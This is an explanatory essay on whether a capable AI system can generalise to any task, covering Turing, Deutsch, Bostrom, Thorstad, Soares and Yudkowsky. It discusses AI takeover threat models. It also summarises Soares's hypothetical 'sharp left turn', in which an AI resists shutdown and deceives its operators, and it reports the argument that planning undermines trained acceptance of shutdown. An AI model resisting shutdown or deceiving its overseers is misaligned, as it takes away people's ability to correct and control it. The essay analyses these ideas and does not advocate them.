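# Capability generalisation arguments: whether a system that becomes capable can take on any task

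## What the argument claims and the steps it takes

A capability generalisation argument is an argument that once an AI system is capable enough, no fixed limit confines it to the tasks or level of ability it started with. People use such arguments to conclude that advanced AI could master any field of work, and some also conclude that it could take control from humanity.

A defender of the argument would say that a language model that writes software well could also design a vaccine or run a political campaign, perhaps after some delay, because the skills it uses to trace a fault through a large program would also help in a laboratory or a campaign office. A sceptic would reply that programming is easier to learn than those tasks. A program runs or fails within seconds and there is an enormous amount of public code to learn from, whereas a vaccine trial takes months and each election happens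 only once.

People already use AI for parts of both jobs. In Gavi's *World's first AI-designed vaccine explained* (2026), the immunologist Neil Mabbott describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to search the genetic data of sarbecoviruses, the family that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID, for features that stay the same across strains. They based a vaccine on those features. In its first human trial, the vaccine was safe and produced antibodies that recognise several of these viruses, but the immune responses were modest and only larger trials can show whether it prevents infection. In politics, Griffiths's *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (2026) reports on StarkFreedom, a group that planned to spend up to $2.5 million on four US Senate races and to use AI for its research, polling, legal drafting and campaign content. An activist, Aaron Day, founded the group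 and chose its aim. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a smaller use, with campaigns trying out AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. These cases don't settle the question about the software model, because they show AI doing parts of the work for people who chose the goal, while the argument is about whether one system's ability spreads from job to job.

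### Capability, range and generality

Capability here means what a system can reliably do when it tries, whatever its goals. A domain is a field of related tasks, such as chess, programming or molecular biology. A system's range is the set of tasks it can do and how well it can do each. Capability generalisation is the spread of capability from the tasks a system was trained on to other tasks.

A widely used scale from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rates a system's performance and breadth separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the performance levels, which are measured against skilled adults: "Competent" means the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Breadth is labelled either narrow or general. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as a virtuoso narrow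 system. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way breadth label and proposed five levels instead. Their objection is strong here because the argument is about ability spreading from a few domains to many, and a two-way label hides almost all of that spread.

A narrow system works in one domain, and people must rebuild or retrain it before it can work in another. Even within its domain, a classic narrow system typically needs a human to reconfigure it after a small change of context, as *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes. General intelligence is the ability to learn and do tasks in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers dispute how broad that ability must be and who or what has it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and depth of skill that mark human thinking, and finds that the models of its day lacked many of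 the core abilities. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues also required breadth and depth, but concluded that current language models already qualify. They disagree largely because they apply different standards. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that Chen and colleagues require neither perfection nor mastery of every task, since no individual human has either. *A Definition of AGI* tests a list of separate human abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

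### Up, across and into control

The argument has three steps, and writers often take them in one stride.

The step up is the inference that a system with some skill at a task can reach any level of skill at it. People usually express this as the claim that human performance is not a natural stopping point. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls human intelligence "by no means a limit" because artificial systems could run hundreds of times faster than people, work with far more information at once and cooperate in larger groups.

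Whether more computing power helps depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has nine squares, so there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, and symmetry makes most of them duplicates. A patient child can learn never to lose. Two players who have learned this will always draw, and a thousandfold increase in computing power would not improve their results. Chess is also finite, so perfect play exists there too, but no human comes close to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest human player in history. The best programs are far stronger than he is, and writing one that beats him is no longer especially hard. Human skill is close to the limit in noughts and crosses and far below it in chess, but we could not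 have learned this by looking only at human players.

Real tasks lie somewhere in between. In vaccine design, there is probably a lot of room to improve on the best human teams, who can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible molecules. A political campaign is harder to judge. If most voters have made up their minds, a perfect strategist might do only slightly better than a very good one.

The step across goes from one domain to all domains. It looks most secure when the domains are similar. A model that writes good Python will probably write decent JavaScript, because nearly all of the work is the same. Running a campaign is much further from writing Python, since it involves rivals who respond, facts that go out of date, and volunteers who stop turning up. The distance between two domains depends on how much of the underlying work they share, which may not be obvious from how the tasks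 look. A weaker form of this step replaces "all domains" with "many domains" or "every domain that matters to people". It is easier to defend and, for most practical purposes, nearly as important.

The last step goes from ability in all domains to AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Aguirre's essay makes the full argument, including this step, and is mainly concerned with a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Aguirre argues that such a system would have every incentive to improve itself, and that people would either hand it power or lose power to it. This reasoning depends heavily on autonomy and incentive. Neither follows from breadth of skill, as Aguirre acknowledges in describing current systems that are general but need constant human oversight. The conditions for a takeover,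 such as access to resources and weak resistance, need a separate argument.

Each step can hold even if the others fail. A chess program has become very strong at one task without becoming able to do others. One can also imagine a system with the breadth of a well-read adult that is no better than one in any domain. Takeover might not even require mastery of every domain, since great strength in a few, such as hacking and persuasion, might be enough. So a critic can't rule out takeover just by showing that no system will ever master everything. A defender who shows that one system could do so still needs a further argument that it would take over.

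### What "can" means

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "can". When someone says the software model can design a vaccine, they may mean that it could with unlimited resources, that it could with more training or the right tools, or that it can now.

The answer is very probably yes in principle, meaning that the system gets as much time, memory, data and further learning as it needs. A model that writes and runs programs can use a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that any other machine can, and some program could work through the candidate molecules one by one. A program could also work through campaign plans if someone supplied the data about voters. But the in-principle reading permits almost anything. It even counts a computer as able to guess a 256-bit encryption key by trying every possibility, although there are 2²⁵⁶ keys, about 10⁷⁷, and a computer that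 tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the in-principle reading in mind when he called human brains extremely general in a dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

The second reading gives the model a realistic amount of help: protein-modelling software, laboratory results and further training on biology, or, for the campaign, polling data, a budget and permission to contact voters. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly distinguish AI that can learn to do a task from AI that can do it out of the box, and they prefer to measure the former because one can time the learning. The timing matters because, if the software model needs about as much extra training as a new vaccine model built from nothing, its makers have built a second narrow system on top of the first, and its capability has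 not spread. The claim becomes interesting when the second domain takes much less training than the first.

That leaves what the model can do "in practice", with the resources and access it has now, and here there is evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model known mainly for technical work such as coding, scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Such proteins are useful in drug and vaccine research, though they are a long way short of a tested vaccine. Most customers could not repeat the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and the generally available Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards send many biology questions to less capable models. The range of tasks that one trained system can do in practice therefore depends on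 who is using it.

The nearest test of whether the model could handle the campaign is an attempt to start a business. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business, partly because the infrastructure this required was not yet in place. A campaign would also take months to carry out after the planning was done, and it would face opponents. On this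 evidence, the software model can now plan a campaign, but we don't yet know whether it can run one.

### A slip about resources

Moving between these readings can lead to the mistake of inferring from "for every task, some amount of resources suffices" that "one fixed amount of resources suffices for every task". Let S(t, r) mean "resources r suffice for task t". The first statement is ∀t ∃r S(t, r) and the second is ∃r ∀t S(t, r), so they differ only in the order of the quantifiers. Suppose that task 1 needs one gigabyte of memory, task 2 needs two, and so on without end. For each task, there is a machine that can do it. But a machine with 100 gigabytes can do only the first hundred tasks, and no machine with a fixed amount of memory can do them all.

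The problem is less serious when the list of tasks is finite. A system that meets the largest requirement on the list can do any single task on it. But such a system may still be more than anyone can build, and resources that are enough for any one field may not be enough for all of them together. Goldfeder and colleagues take this point to the limiting case, in which a fixed amount of energy E is split evenly among n tasks, so each gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The calculation is correct if each task has to be learned from scratch. If tasks share skills, however, the thousandth may need very little extra energy after the first 999, and the even split greatly overstates the energy needed for breadth. How much tasks share is one of the main things the two sides need to find out.

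The opposite mistake is to argue that a given system will stay near its current level of ability because no system can do everything. A system could fail at infinitely many tasks and still outperform people at every task people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this mistake. They deny that any intelligence is truly general, but they want to see AI built that would learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do.

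### The models of late 2026 and the four positions

The leading models are already broad by any ordinary standard. Anthropic lists scores for Fable 5.2 of 69.9% on a software engineering test, 74.6% on scientific research tasks and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, so it is more useful to compare the model with the previous version, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 did better on every test in the list, but by very different amounts, with simulated robotics rising from 27.6% to 64.9% and computer use only from 83.5% to 89.3%. During testing before release, the model also helped to solve two open problems in black-hole physics. Mollick calls the result "Jagged AGI", expert in most areas and oddly weak in others. When asked to recreate a famous literature course, the model first produced a website that he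 found accurate but joyless, and it did not detect the problem by itself. This breadth is weaker evidence for generalisation than it looks, because a company can also achieve it by training a model on each domain in turn.

There are four competing positions on what such systems could become. People who argue from universal computation hold that a computer with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, so no task is closed to AI in principle. Others emphasise general thinking skills, such as planning and learning from mistakes, and expect a system that acquires them in one domain to apply them in all the others. Defenders of specialisation reply that every intelligence, including human intelligence, is good only within a limited range, and that concentrating finite resources works better than spreading them. A fourth group accepts that AI could have any breadth of ability but denies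 that this amounts to power, because control over the world also depends on resources, access and either winning other people's cooperation or defeating them.

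## The case from universal computation

The oldest argument that AI can take on any task starts from a mathematical result. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that can do the work of any other computing machine, given a written description of that machine. This property is called universality. If brains and AI systems are both universal computers, they may differ greatly in speed and memory, but each can carry out every type of computation that the other can.

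### Turing's universal machine

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a simple machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, or changes its state. A table lists the response to every combination of state and symbol, and two machines with the same table behave in the same way.

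One of Turing's first example machines prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 for ever. In state 1, on a blank square, it prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2. In state 2 it skips a square, in state 3 it prints 1, and in state 4 it skips another square and goes back to state 1.

Turing then found a way to write any such table on a tape. He turned each line into a string of letters and each letter into a digit. The first line of the example becomes 313325311, in which 31 stands for state 1, 3 for a blank, 32 for the symbol 0, 5 for a move to the right and 311 for state 2. The lines, separated by 7s, form one long number that describes the machine completely.

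The universal machine starts with a description of this kind on its tape. Next to it, the machine keeps a running record of what the copied machine's tape, current square and state would be. To imitate one step, the universal machine searches the description for the line that begins with the state and symbol in the latest record. It prints a 0 or 1 if that line calls for one, writes a new record with the changes the line prescribes, and starts again. Its own table never changes. Getting different behaviour only requires putting a different description on the tape, which is roughly what happens when a laptop opens a new program.

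A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time can carry out any computation that a machine can, because no step is harder than comparing two short strings and copying one of them. Turing also argued for the converse, that a machine can do whatever a person does when calculating. A person calculating on squared paper uses a finite stock of symbols, has a finite number of relevant states of mind and takes in only a few squares at a glance. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A person has to tick off the digits, and a machine can do that too. Turing conceded that such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition", but his conclusion gained support from the logician Alonzo Church, who had reached an equivalent definition by a very different route. The argument covers only work that follows a definite method, and it does not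 show that all thinking does.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, writes in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that "all thinking is a form of computation". He infers that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, except where they lack the speed or memory, and he expects technology to equalise both.

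In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch divides the argument into a hardware half and a software half. The hardware half applies Turing's result to brains. A brain can run any program, given enough time and memory, and if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than we do, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Deutsch accepts that there are practical limits, since people die before they have had every possible conversation, and some route-planning problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. To the objection that some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, need special hardware, he replies that any such hardware is a piece of brain that exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it.

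The software half is about understanding. Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that all explanations are created in basically the same way, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. On his view, anyone who can do this can come to understand whatever anyone else can. Deutsch calls such a being a universal explainer and counts any AGI as one, and therefore as a person.

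He also thinks that humans acquired this ability in one leap, a "jump to universality". Number systems show what he means. Roman numerals need new letters as the numbers get bigger, while ten digits and the rule of place value are enough to write every whole number. This small change in the rules makes the range unlimited, so no later system can write a whole number that the digits can't. If explanation works in the same way, no AI could understand things that are beyond humans in the way that human explanations are beyond ants.

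The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, much as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something that automation couldn't supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural. But Rees suggested only that other minds might explain things we can't, not that anything was inexplicable to every mind. Deutsch can rule this out only by assuming that all explaining is of one kind, which is the point in dispute.

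Deutsch tells the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. On this view, apes, people and laptops all have universal hardware, so software must explain why only people have explained quantum theory. Turing proved that one machine can imitate all the others, but nobody has proved that one kind of mind can understand everything that any mind can.

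Patel presses Deutsch on differences between people. Between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, brain damage aside, what they lack is knowledge, culture or interest. He compares them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel then brings up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that an unmeasured cause may explain this, such as adults unconsciously treating children with certain features alike. Such explanations are possible, but they make the theory very hard to test, since any lasting failure to understand something can be put down to the wrong culture or too little interest.

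A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one fragment of a word. A clerk who did one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce that fragment, and might finish without knowing what the sentence was about. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes a milder case in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult new proof, but couldn't explain the intuition behind it when his adviser asked. He only really understood the result years later, after helping to write a different proof.

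A small test of Deutsch's claim came in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain puzzles must take to solve. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. He and his colleagues prepared a clearer version before OpenAI published it. Two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) presented an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People quickly caught up with a proof that experts couldn't follow at first, as Deutsch would predict, but this is one case, from a field in which every step of an argument can be checked.

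### One premise, two conclusions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* credits Turing with concluding from universality that a computer with the right program could rival the brain. Demis Hassabis makes a similar appeal to Turing machines. The argument is that whatever the brain does is a computation, and a universal machine can carry out any computation, so some program would make the machine do what the brain does. This argument gives no reason to think that machines would stop at the human level.

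Deutsch applies the same premise in the other direction. He argues that if a computer can imitate a brain, a brain with enough paper can imitate a computer, so superintelligence can't differ from us in kind. Both conclusions can be true. A mind exactly like a human one but a million times faster would have no type of thought that we lack, yet it would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Anyone competing with it would care much more about its speed than about the type of thought they shared.

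Much depends on Deutsch's claim that technology can even out differences in speed and memory between people and AI systems. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain easily or at will. A company can double an AI system's hardware by buying more chips, but nobody yet knows how to double the speed of a brain. People can use AI as a tool, but they still read its conclusions at human speed. Technology that closes the gap might arrive decades after the AI systems it was supposed to match. Deutsch himself thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, in the way that people are.

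Deutsch's account of ordinary AI has held up less well. In the 2019 essay he wrote that all progress in AI had come from narrowing what programs could consider, citing chess engines, which improved by examining fewer and more promising lines of play. This fairly describes chess engines but doesn't fit the language models of 2026, which became more capable through training on a wide range of material and have since found proofs that generations of mathematicians had missed. Either these systems have begun to think in Deutsch's sense, or a great deal of discovery is possible without that kind of thinking.

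### Direct and indirect reach

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a superhuman system could do immediately and what it could do after first building something else. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than we are at ordinary tasks. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to our advantage over other animals.

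These systems differ in their direct reach, the tasks each can do as it stands. If a proof would take one good mathematician 300 years and each step depends on the one before, a speed superintelligence could finish it, but a thousand ordinary mathematicians would mostly get in each other's way. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. The thousand mathematicians would do better at checking a thousand separate proofs. If a problem needs a concept no human would ever think of, neither more speed nor more people will help directly.

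Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the other two. A speed superintelligence could do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI research and design a better kind of mind. A large enough collective could do the same by organising its members well, and a quality superintelligence could invent faster hardware or make copies of itself.

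Bostrom and Deutsch disagree less than they first appear to. Bostrom defines quality superintelligence by what humans can't do in practice, while Deutsch claims only that nothing is beyond us in principle. A theory that would take an unaided human ten thousand years to grasp could fit both views.

Turing's theorem guarantees that a fast machine can run the program of a quality superintelligence, given enough memory. Indirect reach also requires the machine to find that program, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Trying every possible program would be even more hopeless than guessing a 256-bit encryption key, so the machine has to do research, and whether it succeeds depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

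### Whether improvements get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that new ideas usually get harder to find as research goes on. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The fish in shallow water are easy to fool and are caught first, which leaves the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, so they had to spend vastly more on research to keep up the pace.

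Thorstad's target is the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond human intelligence. Bostrom analyses such growth with a simple formula, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the "recalcitrance", or the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose that design effort is proportional to the system's intelligence I, and that recalcitrance is proportional to Iᵖ. Then

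dI/dt = k I¹⁻ᵖ, where k is a positive constant.

If p = −1, every improvement makes the next one easier, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Bostrom assumes this in one of his models. If p = 0, growth is exponential. If p = 1, it is linear, and if p = 2, intelligence eventually grows with the square root of time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the earlier version of the paper, Thorstad rejects the first case on historical grounds. Bostrom had supported it by citing the steady doubling of computing power and assuming that research effort was roughly constant, but that effort had risen steeply. Exponential increases in computing power had also brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

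Yet for every positive p, the solution rises without limit: I(t) = (I₀ᵖ + pkt)^(1/p), where I₀ is the starting level. Diminishing returns can make the wait between improvements very long, but on their own they don't create a level that the system can never pass. Thorstad also describes obstacles that could create one, or at least delay growth for a long time. The laws of physics and the supply of energy limit improvements in chips, and a single slow component can hold back everything else. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth doesn't change, the whole computation is only ten times faster.

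In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author reply to sceptics such as Thorstad. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. In later discussion, the co-author imagined copying a talented engineer called Ava. Every copy would be as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring engineers has to settle for weaker ones. A critic replied that if all the engineers were copies of Ava, they would share the same blind spots and nobody would be there to point them out.

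In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 major open problems in mathematics, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One manuscript gave a faster method for multiplying matrices, an operation on grids of numbers that mathematicians had been trying to speed up for decades. Thorstad holds that easy problems run out because of the nature of the problems, so AI researchers can't escape this. But the release suggests that how easy a problem is also depends on who is trying to solve it. The AI solved under 10% of the problems it tried, which gives Thorstad some support, since the rest may be harder.

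### What no machine can do, and what costs too much

A Turing machine has unlimited tape, but a brain, a person with a notebook and a data centre all have finite memory, so each can carry out only computations whose intermediate results fit in that memory.

Some tasks remain impossible even with endless tape. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then one could write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can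 exist.

Turing's own proof concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. He showed that a machine built to answer it would eventually reach its own description and have to look up a digit that it had not yet computed.

This limit gives little reason to think that any ordinary job will stay out of AI's reach. It rules out any single method that can decide, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. If brains are computers, the limit also applies to people, so it doesn't identify a task that only humans can do.

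Other tasks are possible but provably time-consuming. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n, if no rule limits the number of moves. Their proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Positions on large boards can encode every problem that is solvable in exponential time, and a descendant of Turing's argument shows that some of those problems have no fundamentally faster solution. If perfect play took exactly 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more rows and columns. If a rule ended games after a moderate number of moves, a computer could solve the problem with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody has proved that it would still need exponential time. The theorem covers only perfect play on ever larger boards, so it doesn't rule out a program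 that beats every human on the usual board.

Computer scientists used to have a much longer list of probable limits, many of which rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for 300 switches is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods existed, but Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every method would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. Researchers then showed that if this was true, many other problems must also be slow to solve.

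The evidence for conjectured limits on how fast a problem can be solved came largely from failed attempts to beat them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from about 2024 whose first reason for believing in several related limits is that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. The writer adds that this is not mathematical evidence. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model then found a method for 3-SAT whose exponent is proportional to n log log n / √(log n). For large enough n this falls below any fixed fraction of n, so the exponential time hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model also found a refutation, which Anthropic published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Because conjectured limits rest largely on what people have tried and failed to do, they can't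 support a claim about what a more capable system will never do.

The refutation did not make any real puzzle easier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. The method also does not help with the travelling salesman problem, the route-planning task Deutsch used as his example of something too slow to finish. The results that had assumed the hypothesis lost their support but were not disproved, and some of those problems may be hard for other reasons.

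Universal computation therefore puts no computable task permanently beyond AI, but it doesn't guarantee that any task can be done with a practical amount of time and computing power. For example, it doesn't rule out a model that writes software also designing a vaccine, but the work could take more than a year, or even longer than the lifetime of the sun. That time includes finding the right program as well as running it. The model that turns to political campaigns also faces limits on forecasting and persuasion, which a faster computer wouldn't necessarily remove.

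## The case from general thinking skills

Even if some program exists for every task, an AI system still has to find or learn that program in a reasonable time. People who argue from general thinking skills believe that ordinary training can supply most of what the system needs. Very different jobs benefit from the same skills, such as forming accurate beliefs, planning ahead, breaking a large problem into smaller ones and noticing mistakes. On this view, a system that practises these skills on enough varied tasks will be able to use them on tasks that nobody trained it for.

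Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrate the idea with two drivers in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alice has just moved to a new town and memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere in town and plan around rush-hour traffic. Beth would need a new map in another town, but she could still use her map-reading skill there.

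### Soares's argument

The best-known version of the argument is Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers want it to. Soares starts from the claim that many different training situations teach a system "the same instrumental lessons" about how to think accurately and usefully. A model that plans badly will lose at video games and write programs that crash, so training on either should improve its planning. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, adds that a model becomes more capable even when its training goes wrong. If developers accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it would know less about the weather than they had hoped, but it would still have learned a lot.

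Soares then claims that these lessons have a simple structure, just as a few laws of arithmetic explain countless facts about adding up bags of apples and sharing them out. Learning to add lets a child handle a fifth bag, which memorising the answers for up to four bags would not.

Soares concludes from these two claims that good thinking is like an "attractor well". Just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom, systems that start with different tasks would move towards the same general way of thinking. He therefore expects some system to eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats.

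Soares's last premise is that becoming generally capable doesn't determine a system's goals. Accurate beliefs and good plans help with both curing a disease and starting an epidemic, so learning to form them doesn't lead a system to adopt the goals its developers intended. Soares also thinks better planning will undermine some of the restraints developers trained into a system. For example, almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so a trained habit of accepting shutdown would conflict with its plans.

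Soares fears what he calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system starts to work very well in fields far from its training but its alignment fails to keep up. The system doesn't need to redesign itself for this to happen. In his example, a fictional company called OpenMind trains an AI to follow instructions, let certain people remove it from games and answer moral questions correctly. This works until the AI becomes general, and then it starts to resist shutdown and deceive its operators.

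It is hard to deny that many tasks teach some of the same lessons. Soares's claim that general skill is an attractor well, a state that training tends to pull systems into, needs much more support, because training can also settle before it gets there. If a model can score better by learning tricks specific to programming, training may keep improving those tricks without improving its general planning. Soares admits that he is summarising his position here more than defending it.

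### One capacity, and whether it has a threshold

Yudkowsky thinks of general intelligence as one very widely applicable capacity for learning new fields and making plans that span them. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. He traces this ability to something in human brains that chimpanzees lack. He also thinks we underestimate how much tasks have in common because their differences are easier to see. An ancient Greek would have found little resemblance between captaining a ship and working at a forge, but both involve long sequences of skilled actions and constant small corrections.

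A single capacity isn't the only possible explanation. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* questions whether even learning quickly is one skill. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, pick up a new job and spot the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem, but it is far from obvious that they do these things in the same way. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence consists of many skills but see "substantial overlap" between them. Their argument needs only a large enough overlap, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

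Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), arguing that a system is either generally intelligent or it isn't, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to universality, which a machine either has or lacks, and to probability theory, whose rules all follow from a few reasonable requirements for consistent reasoning. Like Deutsch, Ruthenis holds that nothing is beyond human understanding in principle, and adds that we cope with complicated things by grouping their parts into something simpler, as when we think of thousands of traders as a market. Ruthenis argues that any agent that has to cope with a world bigger than its own mind would need the same ability, and concludes that nobody can build an AI that is a brilliant engineer but incapable of scheming, any more than they could build one that can drive blue cars but not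 red ones.

The comparison with universality is weaker than it looks, because a system can be universal without being skilled. Some very simple systems are universal, including a row of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours, but they would take impractically long to do anything useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who share many of Ruthenis's fears, write that generality "admits of degrees". Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't play a simpler board game such as draughts. The methods behind AlphaGo worked for Go, chess and Atari video games, but not for going to the shop to buy milk. Ruthenis thinks this disagreement is mostly about wording, because two minds could have the same general ability but differ in how much memory it has or how often instinct overrides it.

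A gradual improvement can also have a sudden effect. Suppose that each useful idea a system has leads, on average, to r more. One idea then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) ideas, if r is less than 1.

The total is 2 when r = 0.5, 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99. When r reaches 1, the ideas never run out. This is a real threshold, but anyone counting the ideas would see the total climb steeply before r reached 1, which is much more warning than Ruthenis expects.

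The progress of language models since 2023 is hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's theory. The essay describes how a model can be told that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1 and then work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. Ruthenis believed that the model was filling in a blank in a ready-made template, and that it had similar templates for whole fields such as philosophy but no way to create new ones. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was even more confident that language models would not become AGI. A year later, OpenAI's models had resolved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Either such models are still below the threshold, in which case systems below it can do a great deal of original work, which Ruthenis had denied, or they have crossed it without suddenly becoming good at everything.

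Ruthenis allows that a system might be weak when it first gains general intelligence, and look just like an advanced system without it. Humans likewise lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Such a delay could reconcile the theory with the mathematics results, but it also means that almost nothing a model does, short of outwitting everyone, could show whether it has crossed the threshold.

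### Whether goals spread as far as skills

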